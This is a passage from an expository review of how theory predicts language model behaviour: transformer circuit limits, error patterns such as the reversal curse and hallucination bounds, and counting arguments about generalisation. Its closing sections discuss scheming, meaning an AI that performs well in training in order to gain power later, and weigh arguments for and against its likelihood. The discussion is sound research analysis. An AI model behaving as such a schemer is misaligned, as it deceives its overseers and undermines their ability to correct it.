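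Zhiyuan Li and colleagues reached a similar result with circuits in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024). They showed that a transformer can simulate any circuit with *T* gates by writing *T* steps. They also proved that, if TC0 and NC1 differ, constant-depth transformers can solve the five-cup problem only with a chain of thought.

These results do not guarantee that a trained model will use its steps well. Merrill and Sabharwal say they studied what transformers can express, not what they can learn. Hahn's limit still applies to each forward pass, so in a very long string, attention must be sharp enough to pick out the next bit from the others, or the running total will be wrong.

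### Why models failed at multiplication

A transformer can fail at a task because no setting of its weights would solve it, because training doesn't find a setting that does, or because training finds one that works only on inputs about as long as those it was trained on. Each cause needs a different remedy, but people easily confuse them, as they have with multiplication.

In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Nouha Dziri and colleagues used long multiplication to argue that transformers break down as problems need more steps. Their formal argument splits the task into *n* multiplications by a single digit, followed by one addition. If each multiplication has the same fixed chance of being wrong and the addition is always right, a wrong answer becomes almost certain as *n* grows, because the errors rarely cancel out. The calculation is correct, but like LeCun's, it assumes a fixed error rate.

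Multiplication is in TC0. The school method turns the product of two *n*-digit numbers into a sum of *n* shifted numbers, and adding many numbers reduces to counting, which voting gates do well. In *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024), David Chiang cites constant-depth circuits that can even multiply many numbers together. Li and colleagues proved that transformers can compute everything in TC0 if their width may grow as a power of *n*. So for numbers of any length, some transformer can multiply them in a single pass, although a given network may be too small.

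Such proofs often allow a different network for each maximum length. Yang, Watson and colleagues (2025) accept such designs in *The Transformer Cookbook*, a collection of hand-built transformers, but only with a statement of how the number of weights grows with the maximum length. Without that growth rate, a proof that some network can multiply shows little about networks of realistic size.

In *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023), Deng and colleagues compared three ways of training GPT-2. One version learned to give the answer immediately, and another learned to write out the steps first. The third also gave only the answer, but it learned to do the equivalent work internally from a teacher model that wrote out the steps. The table shows the accuracy of the smallest, 12-layer model.

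| Training of GPT-2 Small | Four-digit products | Five-digit products | School word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 29% | 1% | 13% |
| Steps learned internally | 97% | 10% | 20% |
| Steps written out | 100% | 100% | 41% |

The network has the same architecture in every row, and another kind of training taught it to do four-digit multiplication in one pass. Its poor score after ordinary training was therefore a failure of learning. On five-digit multiplication, the internal method helped GPT-2 Small much less, but it raised GPT-2 Medium's score from 2 to 96 per cent. GPT-2 Medium's 24 layers may have given it room for more internal steps, but its additional weights may also explain the gain.

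Written steps don't help much if the model hasn't learned to carry them out. *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024) reports that GPT-4, writing out its steps, got 77 per cent of the shortest multiplication problems right and practically none of the longest. The far smaller GPT-2 Small, fine-tuned on worked examples, got practically all of them right at every length.

Sometimes researchers can explain why training misses a solution. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave transformers a list of connections between points and the task of finding which points were linked by a path. They proved that a simplified transformer with *L* layers can handle paths of up to 3ᴸ steps (nine steps for two layers), because each layer can triple the distance covered.

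The researchers then trained an ordinary two-layer transformer on random networks of 20 points. It was almost perfect on new networks of the same kind, but when they tested it on two separate chains of ten points, it almost never got a whole network right. No path in these chains is longer than nine steps, which the transformer was able to trace. It had instead learned to guess that two points were joined by a path if each had many connections. The training data encouraged this shortcut because some paths were too long for the transformer to trace, and the shortcut helped with those. When the researchers removed these examples, the transformer learned the exact method.

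A network can also learn a task on short inputs and fail on long ones. Chiang and Cholak trained transformers to report whether a string of bits begins with a 1. Those trained on strings of about ten bits did hardly better than chance on strings of 1,000 bits, because their attention to the first bit was diluted across the longer string. If the first position's attention score is 3 points above the others', it receives 69 per cent of the attention among 10 positions but only 2 per cent among 1,000.

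Chiang and Cholak fixed this by multiplying all attention scores by log *n*. Even a small advantage in score then keeps the first position's share of attention at about half, however long the string. The networks learned the task perfectly, including on the long strings. The change also raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, of a translation system trained only on short sentences from 11.4 to 12.4 on longer ones.

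### Two conclusions that the theorems do not support

In a February 2026 survey of these limits, Yuan and colleagues wrote that transformers with constant depth and finite precision cannot compute multi-digit addition without writing intermediate steps. They reasoned that a carry may have to pass through every column, and that each layer can move it only one position. A transformer with *M* layers would then fail whenever a carry had to travel more than *M* columns.

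But a network can work out a carry without following it one column at a time. In 4,627 + 5,378, the thousands, hundreds and tens columns each add up to 9, so each passes on a carry only if it receives one. To find out whether a carry reaches the thousands, the network only has to find the nearest column to the right that doesn't add up to 9, which attention can look up directly, and check whether its sum is at least 10. Here that is the units column, which adds up to 15, so the carry reaches the thousands and the total is 10,005.

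Engineers call this method carry lookahead, and it shows that addition is in AC0. For binary numbers *a* and *b*, let *g*ⱼ mean that both digits in column *j* are 1, so the column starts a carry. Let *p*ⱼ mean that at least one of them is 1, so the column passes a carry on. Counting columns from the right, the carry into column *i* is

*c*ᵢ = OR over all *j* < *i* of (*g*ⱼ AND *p*ⱼ₊₁ AND … AND *p*ᵢ₋₁)

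One layer of gates computes every *g* and *p*, a second computes the ANDs, and a third computes the ORs. A few more layers then give the digits of the sum, and the depth is the same for ten digits as for ten thousand. Li and colleagues also proved that transformers of constant depth can compute everything in AC0 if they are wide enough, so the survey's claim is false.

The mistake was to treat addition as a case of pointer chasing, in which each step determines where to look next. Following arbitrary pointers may well require many steps, but carries are a special case with a shortcut, so a limit on the general problem doesn't extend to them. GPT-3 got most five-digit sums wrong when it had to answer immediately, but this is evidence only of what it had learned.

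The survey also cites low scores on two mathematics benchmarks. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 23.44 per cent on MathArena Apex, and GPT-5.2 Pro scored 29.2 per cent on Tier 4 of FrontierMath. Yuan and colleagues reasonably attribute these scores to the "intrinsic difficulty" of the problems, but they conclude that transformers' limitations on such tasks come from "fundamental architectural properties, not merely from training or data deficiencies".

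Neither the theorems nor the low scores of early 2026 show that the transformer architecture rules out difficult mathematics. The theorems describe how a single pass fails as inputs grow without limit, whereas a competition problem is one short text. One Apex problem asks for the largest number that satisfies an inequality for every polygon drawn along the lines of a chessboard. It takes only a few sentences to state, and the hard part is finding an argument. Leading models also write long chains of thought on such problems, which puts them outside the TC0 bound. Nine months after the survey, Alpöge and Claude, which is also a transformer, proved the Riemann hypothesis.

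Guo (2026) goes further in a doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon*, and claims to prove an accuracy ceiling that no amount of training can change. Guo calculates the ceiling from a model's number of layers and its width, and puts it between 19 and 31 reasoning steps in the 12 architectures tested. Guo uses it to explain why reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 do worse than systems with tools. Yet in Sinha and colleagues' test, R1 made over 100 additions in a single turn. The two works may count steps differently, but if the ceiling depends that much on what counts as a step, it would be difficult to use as a forecast.

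### What the theorems predicted correctly

Some of the predictions were precise. Ye and colleagues trained simplified transformers on their path-finding task. Networks with two layers were at least 99 per cent accurate only for points within 9 steps of each other, and networks with three layers only for points within 27, as their theorem predicted. Hahn's analysis also correctly identified a weakness on long inputs and a mechanism that Chiang and Cholak could change. Their change worked on human language as well as on strings of bits.

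The theorems also correctly implied that written steps matter. GPT-2 Small's accuracy on five-digit products rose from 1 to 100 per cent when it learned to write out the steps, and R1 was far better at keeping long running totals than DeepSeek-V3, which had to answer immediately. However, people were already prompting models to reason step by step in 2022, before the main theorems about chain of thought, so the theory mostly explained this success after the fact.

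The TC0 bound doesn't explain either of these examples, and they don't confirm it, because multiplication and running totals both lie inside TC0. Models that answer immediately fail at much easier problems than those the bound rules out, probably because they have too few layers for the problem sizes tested or because they don't learn the solution in training.

A task such as the five cups would be a better test because it probably lies outside TC0. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest using such experiments to learn about the complexity classes themselves. If a transformer trained on small examples solved larger ones perfectly in a single pass, that would hint that the problem is in TC0 after all.

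## Error patterns predicted from the training objective

The theorems about transformers concern what a network could compute with any weights. Other researchers have used the training objective to predict which mistakes a trained network is likely to make. Their predictions have the best record of any based on structure, partly because they describe tendencies instead of claiming that something is impossible.

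### Probable answers

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) started from the fact that language models are trained to predict the next word, as do critics who dismiss the models. They predicted that a model would do a task better when the correct answer was a probable piece of text, even on tasks with only one right answer, where probability should be irrelevant. They avoided the Redescription Fallacy because they drew no conclusion about what the models could not do.

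Their reasoning uses Bayes' rule. For a given input, a good predictor favours the output with the highest

*P*(output | input) ∝ *P*(input | output) · *P*(output)

*P*(input | output) measures how well the input fits a possible answer, and *P*(output) measures how common that answer is as text. If a network decoded a secret message with complete certainty, only one answer would fit and *P*(output) wouldn't matter. Networks are rarely that certain, so common text has an advantage. McCoy and colleagues claimed only that a network's errors should look as if it carried out this calculation, not that it actually does so.

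One of their coded messages read "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?", and GPT-4 decoded the last word as "own". Suppose, for illustration, that the coded letters favour "owl" by 20 to 1, but that "own" is 100 times as likely in that sentence. Then "own" is five times as likely as "owl" overall. If the model decoded more carefully, so that the letters favoured "owl" by 1,000 to 1, "owl" would be ten times as likely as "own". The bias towards likely words should therefore matter less as a model becomes more certain of its decoding.

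The main test in "Embers of Autoregression" used rot-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. The test started with 100 sentences from a news site. Replacing some of the words with unlikely ones made the sentences less probable, and shuffling the words made them less probable still. GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of the original sentences correctly but only 13 per cent of the shuffled ones. The coded versions were about equally improbable, so the difference came from the probability of the decoded text.

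Another prediction was that models would do better at common tasks than at equally simple rare ones. GPT-4 was tested on decoding messages in which every letter had been shifted the same number of places along the alphabet. It got 82 per cent right when the shift was one place and 76 per cent when it was three, the cipher Julius Caesar made famous, but only 2 per cent when it was two. It decoded at least half of the messages in rot-13, a shift of 13 places, and less than 3 per cent for every other shift. Accuracy did not follow frequency exactly, since rot-13 is the most common of these ciphers online but GPT-4 did better with a shift of one.

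GPT-4 put words in alphabetical order correctly 80 per cent of the time, but in reverse alphabetical order only 32 per cent of the time. Its results with numbers helped to rule out the explanation that sorting backwards is simply harder, because it sorted them about equally well in ascending order (82 per cent) and descending order (80 per cent). Web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as its reverse, but mentions the two orders for numbers about equally often.

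Training a model to reason improved its scores without removing the pattern. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. It decoded 92 per cent of the most probable sentences and 47 per cent of the least probable. Both scores were far higher than GPT-4's, but the gap between them was wider, at 45 percentage points compared with 38.

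The difference in accuracy between common and rare tasks had mostly disappeared, though it returned when the researchers made the tasks harder. The model also used more tokens on rare tasks, which a test of accuracy alone would have missed. For example, o1-preview scored 100 per cent when forming acronyms from the first letter of each word and 99.9 per cent when using the second letter, but the second-letter version took far more tokens.

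The evidence from 2026 covers older or smaller models. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) reports a way to generate better instructions for models, and these instructions helped more with rare shifts than with common ones. In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) gave small Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models random strings of letters and asked which shift had produced them. Because the strings were random, no answer was better than any other, yet each model consistently chose some shifts more often than others. These results show that the bias persists in such models, but they do not measure its size in the strongest models of late 2026, which can also write a program to decode a cipher.

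### Facts learned in one direction

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that language models that have learned "A is B" from their training text often can't produce A when given B. A person who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also say who the first woman in space was, but a model that has learned the same fact may be unable to.

The training objective may explain why. When a model trains on the sentence "A is B", the loss includes −log *p*(B | A), so the update makes B more probable after A. Answering the reverse question requires a high *p*(A | B). Bayes' rule connects these two probabilities, but a network's outputs don't have to satisfy it. The network could store the fact so that B also leads back to A, but this wouldn't lower the loss on a sentence in which A comes first. Training can therefore leave the reverse direction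 unlearned.

Berglund and colleagues tested this with invented celebrities. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on sentences such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", with 30 paraphrases of each fact. The largest version named the right person from the description 96.7 per cent of the time, but gave the right description from the name 0.1 per cent of the time. When the model had learned a fact with the name first and was then given the description, it assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one. Larger models did no better, and neither did models trained on other facts in both orders.

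If the fact was in the prompt, however, GPT-3 reversed it almost perfectly. In that case the model does not need to have stored the link from B to A during training, because attention can find B in the prompt and copy the name that appears with it. This shows that the models could reverse a statement and that the failure lay in how they learned facts during training.

The effect also seemed to appear outside controlled experiments. GPT-4 correctly named a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but when asked about those same parents, it named the celebrity child only 33 per cent of the time. This is weaker evidence, because the researchers didn't know how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training data.

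Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the explanation more directly in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*. They analysed a simplified one-layer transformer that scores each possible answer by adding up weights for the words in the question, and proved that training on "A is B" leaves the weights from B to every possible A equal. All names therefore get the same score, which matches what Berglund and colleagues saw in GPT-3.

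Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, trained models to fill in hidden words, which gives them practice at predicting A from B. On the invented celebrities, this raised accuracy on reversed questions from near zero to 45 per cent for a Gemma model and 86.4 per cent for BERT, an older model built for filling gaps. When the researchers never hid A, accuracy fell to zero. Even with the improvement, the networks still seemed to store the two directions as separate entries rather than as a single record of the fact.

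Other changes to the training also help:

- Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact. Accuracy at naming people from invented biographies rose from 0 to 99 per cent. With real celebrities and a small model, the rate of naming the child of a given parent rose only from 0.9 to 3.6 per cent.
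- Ma and colleagues added sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice", which contain no reversed facts. A model with a billion weights then answered up to 50 per cent of reversed questions correctly, compared with almost none before.
- Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, found that the problem eased in models they trained from scratch on networks of related facts.

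Some of these models were still autoregressive transformers, so the architecture does not rule out learning a fact in both directions. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that ordinary next-token training on a fact in one order does little to teach a model the fact in the reverse order.

That claim still held for a much stronger model. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) fine-tuned Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on facts about invented celebrities. When it answered immediately, it failed on reversed questions even with 16 attempts. After they trained it to reason about what it had learned, it did better by guessing and checking. Asked who had swum with the Kraken, it went through the names it remembered, recalled what each person was known for, and looked for a match. Each check recalled a fact in the direction the model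 had learned it. Its success rate on a single attempt remained low, well below its rate when the facts were in the prompt.

In everyday use the effect has become much smaller. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They first checked whether a model could reproduce each fact in its original context, then asked about it in both directions. Without reasoning, GPT-5 correctly answered 82.9 per cent of questions in the article's order and 74 per cent in reverse. With reasoning, the gap fell from 9 points to 2. But GPT-5 had probably read many of these facts in both orders elsewhere, so the small gap doesn't show that it learns differently from GPT-3.

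Calderon and colleagues also found that reversed questions were no harder than others in multiple-choice form. They concluded that models know the association in both directions but have trouble recalling it. But a multiple-choice question includes the correct name, so another explanation is that the model starts from that name and checks the description in the direction it learned, as Gemini did.

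### Facts seen only once

Language models sometimes state falsehoods as facts, which researchers call hallucination. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, derived a minimum rate for one kind of hallucination from the statistics of the training data. They considered arbitrary facts, such as an obscure person's birthday, which nobody can work out from a general rule.

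Suppose that the training text contains *n* statements of such facts, drawn at random from everything people write about. To estimate how many facts in new text the model has never seen, remove one of the *n* statements at random and look for the same fact among the rest. It will be missing exactly when it appeared only once. This gives the Good–Turing estimate:

share of unseen facts in new text ≈ (number of facts seen exactly once) / *n*

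The estimate's error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*. If a fifth of the statements appear only once, about a fifth of the arbitrary facts in new text will be absent from the training data.

The next step depends on calibration, which means that a model's probabilities match how often things really happen. A calibrated model has to give about a fifth of its probability to statements it has never seen, because that is how often they occur in new text. But it can't tell which of them are true. For an unfamiliar person, one birthday is correct and 364 are wrong, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods. When the model generates text, it will state such falsehoods at about the same rate. Roughly, the bound is

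hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − small corrections

This argument predicts fewer errors about facts that appear many times in the training data. Kalai and Vempala also found no statistical reason for errors about systematic facts, such as sums, which follow a rule that a model could learn.

The miscalibration term means that hallucination is avoidable. Post-training could teach a model to answer "I don't know" whenever it is unsure. Such a model would be a poor predictor of what people write, but it would state fewer falsehoods. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) extended the analysis to models that can decline to answer, and argued that hallucination persists partly because graders reward guessing.

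Suppose a correct answer scores 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. A guess with probability *p* of being right then has an expected score of *p*, so guessing is never worse than admitting ignorance. If a wrong answer instead loses *c* points, the expected score is *p* − *c*(1 − *p*), and guessing scores better on average than "I don't know" only when *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). With a penalty of 3 points, a model should answer only if it is more than 75 per cent sure. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight well-known benchmarks, including GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, that give no credit for expressing uncertainty.

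Recent results only partly fit these accounts. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most and least visited Wikipedia pages. Among facts Gemini 3 Pro could reproduce in context, it directly recalled 84.6 per cent from popular pages and 63.3 per cent from obscure ones. Reasoning reduced this gap from about 21 points to 12.5. Models made more errors on rarer facts, as the bound would suggest. But the bound applies to facts a model has not learned, and Gemini could reproduce 94.5 per cent of even the obscure ones in context. Much of the remaining error came from failures to retrieve facts it had learned, which the Good–Turing argument doesn't cover.

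*Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75.3 per cent of models' wrong answers expressed no doubt. When a question lacked information needed to answer it, models that attempted an answer mentioned the gap or stated an assumption only 5.7 per cent of the time. A system whose training rewarded guessing would behave this way, but these results don't show that graders are the cause. A better test would be to train two copies of a model on the same data, penalise wrong answers in only one, and compare how often each copy guesses.

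It is harder to say how much hallucination has declined, because these two studies used different questions and neither repeated a measurement from 2023. Calderon and colleagues did find that leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall between a quarter and a third of the facts when they answered directly, but only 11 to 12 per cent when they could reason first.

### Why proofs of inevitability predict less

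*Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) reaches a stronger conclusion by diagonalization, the method that the mathematician Georg Cantor used to prove that some infinite sets are larger than others. List all the models in some class as *M*₁, *M*₂, *M*₃ and so on, and list all possible inputs as *s*₁, *s*₂, *s*₃ and so on. Then define a correct answer *f* for each input so that

*f*(*s*ᵢ) ≠ *M*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ)

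Each model is wrong about at least one input, because *f* differs from the first model on the first input, from the second on the second, and so on. If *f*(*s*ᵢ) instead differs from the answers of every model from *M*₁ to *M*ᵢ, each model is wrong about infinitely many inputs. *M*₅, for example, is wrong about *s*₅ and every later input. The paper extends the result to every computable language model.

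The proof is valid, but it doesn't rely on any property of transformers, training or text, so the same construction works against any list of computer programs, including search engines and pocket calculators. It defines the correct answers in terms of the models' outputs, so those answers may have nothing to do with any question people ask. It even counts "I don't know" as an error if *f* gives a different answer.

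A model can also make infinitely many errors and still be almost perfectly reliable. There are infinitely many possible questions longer than a million words, and a model could get all of them wrong without any user noticing. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, a reply from 2025, makes this point in its title. A developer therefore can't use the diagonal proof to predict whether the next model will invent a legal case.

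The other arguments were testable because each named a mechanism, said which errors it should make more common, and implied a comparison.

| Argument | Mechanism | Where errors should be more common | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable answers | Common text has an advantage when the model is uncertain | Improbable answers | Probable answers to the same task |
| Reversal | Training on "A is B" teaches the prediction of B from A | Questions that ask for A | The trained order, or the fact in the prompt |
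| Facts seen once | Training data don't determine arbitrary unseen facts | Rare, arbitrary facts | Frequent or systematic facts |
| Diagonalization | Some function differs from every model on the list | Not specified | None |

Not all of these error patterns were predicted in advance. McCoy and colleagues derived their hypotheses from the training objective and then ran the experiments. Berglund and colleagues found the reversal failure first and only briefly sketched its cause, and people knew that language models hallucinate long before Kalai and Vempala derived their bound. An explanation made after the fact deserves less credit until it predicts something new. The explanation of the reversal curse has since done so. It implied that filling in hidden words would help only if A was sometimes among them, and Coda-Forno and colleagues found this to be the case.

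## Counting arguments, from overfitting to scheming

The predictions about error patterns did well because they started from what training favours. An older style of argument, the counting argument, holds that if most of the networks that would pass training have some property, training will probably produce one that has it. Statisticians reasoned this way when they expected large neural networks to overfit, meaning that they would fit the training examples but fail on new ones. Safety researchers have since used the same form of argument to predict that advanced AI systems will behave well in training for the wrong reasons.

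### Why large networks should have overfitted

Suppose a learner searches a set of |*H*| functions for one that gets all *m* training examples right. A function that is wrong on more than a share ε of cases passes this test with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is less than *e*^(−ε*m*). The chance that any such function in the set passes is therefore at most |*H*| · *e*^(−ε*m*). Setting this equal to a small number δ and solving for ε gives a standard bound, which appears in Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* With probability at least 1 − δ,

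error on new cases ≤ (ln |*H*| + ln(1/δ)) / *m*

There are 128 possible seven-bit inputs, so there are 2¹²⁸ functions that turn seven bits into one. If a learner can choose any of these functions after seeing 64 examples, the bound on its error rate is more than 1, which guarantees nothing. If it can choose from only 1,000 of them, the bound is about 15 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

The bound is a theorem, but it only limits how badly a learner with few options can do. As Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, losing the guarantee doesn't mean the learner will fail. Predicting failure takes a linking assumption, roughly that training picks among the functions that fit without favouring the good ones. After 64 examples, 2⁶⁴ of the seven-bit functions still fit, and a typical one is wrong on half of the remaining inputs. Many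 people accepted the prediction anyway, and one standard textbook warned that a model with no training error "will typically generalize poorly".

### Random labels and double descent

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. They trained an image classifier with about 1.6 million weights, first on the real labels and then on labels assigned at random. They also switched off two regularisers (techniques meant to prevent overfitting): random cropping of the images and a penalty on large weights.

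| Labels | Regularisers | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | On | 100% | 89.05% |
| Real | Off | 100% | 85.75% |
| Random | Off | 100% | 9.78% |

The network could memorise anything, as the last row shows, yet it generalised well when there was a pattern to learn. The same training algorithm, with the same settings, also found weights that fitted random labels, so a defender of the old argument can't reply that the algorithm reaches only a small, safe part of what the network can represent. When the researchers randomised only some of the labels, the network still fitted all the training labels, and its test error rose steadily with the share that were random. Overfitting does occur, but the number of functions that fit the training data doesn't determine how much.

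Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, measured how test error changes as a model grows. One of their models combined fixed random wave functions, called features, and learned only how much of each to use. They trained it on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. As they added features, the test error fell and then rose, as textbook theory predicted. It peaked at 10,000 features, when the model had just enough features to fit every training example and was useless on new ones. With still more features, the error fell again, to below its earlier minimum. This pattern is called double descent.

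At the peak, there is almost no freedom in how the model can fit the data, so it needs large coefficients whose effects cancel out at the training examples but make the curve swing wildly between them. Beyond the peak, many combinations of coefficients fit, and the procedure chose the one with the smallest coefficients. In a one-dimensional example with ten data points, going from 40 features to 4,000 shrank the coefficients from about 695 to 159 and made the curve visibly smoother. The extra ways to fit the data helped because the procedure didn't choose among them at random.

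Belkin and colleagues had built the preference for small weights into the procedure. They found a similar curve in neural networks with one hidden layer without building in that preference, but could say only that the result was compatible with a conjecture that the usual training algorithms have such a preference. Sterkenburg and colleagues add that others had seen such curves decades earlier. They also cite critics who argue that, for several methods other than deep learning, the double descent curve becomes the textbook curve when model size is measured better.

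### Simple functions and large volumes

One proposed explanation is that networks are biased towards simple functions even before training. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) describes a test in which researchers repeatedly gave a small network random weights and recorded which function of seven bits it computed. The functions that came up often were all simple, meaning that a compression program could greatly shorten the list of each function's 128 outputs.

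Mingard and colleagues then varied the strength of this bias to see whether it affected learning. They used a ten-layer network whose bias towards simple functions weakens when its starting weights are more spread out. They trained it on 64 of the 128 inputs until it made no mistakes, and tested it on the other 64. When the target function was simple, the network generalised well with the strong bias and much worse with the weak one. A learner that picked at random from all the functions that fitted the training data did no better than chance, as the counting argument predicts. On very complex targets, every learner did badly.

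The number of functions with complexity *K* grows roughly as 2ᴷ. In the strongly biased network, the probability of each one falls roughly as 2⁻ᴷ, so the two effects cancel and simple functions keep a reasonable share of the total probability. In the weakly biased network, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but the network overfitted because complex functions outnumbered simple ones by an even larger factor. To predict what a network will learn, we therefore need to know how strong its bias towards simple functions is compared with how fast the number of functions grows with complexity.

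The related volume hypothesis holds that, among all the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up far more of the space of possible weights than those that don't, so one picked at random would usually generalise well. Chiang, Ni and colleagues tested this directly in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*. They drew random weights until a network fit a small training set, and its test accuracy was comparable to that of networks trained by gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights in small steps.

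Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that the comparison had understated how well gradient descent generalises. They trained networks to tell handwritten zeros from sevens using 16 images. Random networks that fitted all 16 averaged 82.8 per cent accuracy on new images. Gradient descent reached 83.6 per cent from the starting weights that Chiang and colleagues had used, but 96.3 per cent from standard ones. Making the networks wider improved the accuracy of gradient descent and hardly affected that of random search. In this experiment, the architecture accounts for much of the success and the training algorithm for the rest.

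Theorists have since proved results on both sides. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) studied matrix factorisation, a simplified kind of network that reconstructs a table of numbers from partial measurements. They proved that random search gets worse as the network gets wider, until it does no better than weights drawn without looking at the data. They also proved, under somewhat different assumptions, that random search improves as the network gets deeper, until it is perfect.

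In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) proved a more encouraging result for ReLU networks, a common type whose units output zero for negative inputs. If a small network of width *w* and depth *d* explains the data, then a network chosen at random from the larger ones, of width *W* and depth *D*, that fit *n* examples has an error rate of at most roughly *wdWD*/*n*, ignoring logarithmic factors. This is because we can extend the small network into an enormous number of large ones that compute almost the same function, and these outnumber the networks that generalise badly.

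This theorem assumes that a small network explains the data, which depends on the problem rather than the learner. Sterkenburg and colleagues identify this as the gap in most accounts of why deep learning works. The classical theory proved that choosing from a small class of models protects against overfitting, whatever the problem. They know of no comparable theorem for the simplicity of a single model, partly because a model's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it. The original prediction was wrong because its linking assumption was wrong, but researchers still disagree about why the data people care about suit the biases of neural networks so well, and about how much gradient descent contributes.

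### From functions to goals

The safety version of the argument counts goals instead of functions. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) defines a schemer as an AI that understands how it is being trained and performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, since good behaviour in training would serve many of them. A model that performs well because it has the goal its developers intended must have a much more specific one. So of the goals that would produce good behaviour in training, far more seem to be schemers' goals.

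In the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger presents scheming as the default outcome of machine learning. He borrows a comparison from Ajeya Cotra, in which a child inherits a company and has to choose someone to run it. Some candidates want to help, some want to please, and some want the company for themselves, and the last group will interview as well as the first. Hubinger concludes that we can't tell from a model's behaviour in training which kind it is, so which kind we have depends on inductive biases, which researchers understand poorly.

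Carlsmith is more cautious, and puts the probability of scheming at about 25 per cent. The estimate is for a model that pursues goals coherently, understands its situation, is somewhat better than humans, and has gone through ordinary pretraining and reinforcement learning on varied, long tasks. Carlsmith warns that counting goals can neglect the selection pressure of training, and lists several pressures that may work against schemers. A schemer has to do extra reasoning about when to cooperate, which may reduce its reward. Before a model understands that it is in training, it has no reason to hide a schemer-like goal, so training will penalise the goal whenever it worsens performance. Scheming may also fail as a strategy, because training could keep changing the model's goal even while it behaves well.

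### The objection from overfitting

Belrose and Pope (2024) reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalise. Their example is a network trained on 992 four-digit addition problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that fit the training data has more than 430 million digits. Almost all of these functions get nearly every new problem wrong, but the network learned to add.

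Training can also find the bad networks. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment in which researchers rewarded networks for failing on examples outside the training set. These networks fitted their training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new data, and their weights were often close to those of good networks. Ordinary training, which started with the same set of possible networks, reached 98.5 per cent accuracy on new data.

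Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities should get equal probability when we have no reason to prefer one. The rule works for dice because people make dice to be fair. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) uses Bertrand's paradox to show how it fails elsewhere. If we draw an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, then draw a random straight line across the circle, the probability that the line is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how we draw it. The probability is 1/3 if we choose the line's two ends at random, 1/2 if we choose its distance from the centre, and 1/4 if we choose its midpoint. Each method treats different possibilities as equally likely, so the question has no answer until we know how someone will draw the line.

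Belrose and Pope also doubt that goals are the right things to count. On their view, a trained network has many learned habits rather than a separate slot for a goal, and people describe some patterns of its behaviour as pursuing a goal. This would undermine the picture of training as drawing a goal from a long list. It doesn't rule out that a network's habits could include strategic behaviour, so it is an objection more to the method of counting than to the conclusion.

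The comparison with overfitting also has a weakness. Most of deep learning's successes involve new examples drawn from the same source as the training data, and the error bound assumes this too. Scheming is a prediction about what a model will do when it has an opportunity that training never offered. A network could generalise perfectly to new examples from the same source and still behave differently when given that opportunity. Belrose and Pope cite evidence that good performance in training carries over to test sets that look fairly different, but those tests didn't involve a model with a reason to behave differently in training and testing.

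More data would also remove an overfitted network's mistakes, because each new example rules out some of the functions that fit the earlier examples but are wrong elsewhere. The same remedy worked for a wrong goal in a well-known video game experiment. An agent trained to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level learned to run to the right. Moving the coin in a few per cent of the training levels fixed the problem, because running to the right no longer always earned the reward. An ideal schemer would do well on every training example, so no example would count against it. But if scheming has the disadvantages that Carlsmith describes, training would still select against it to some degree.

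### What a weighted count can establish

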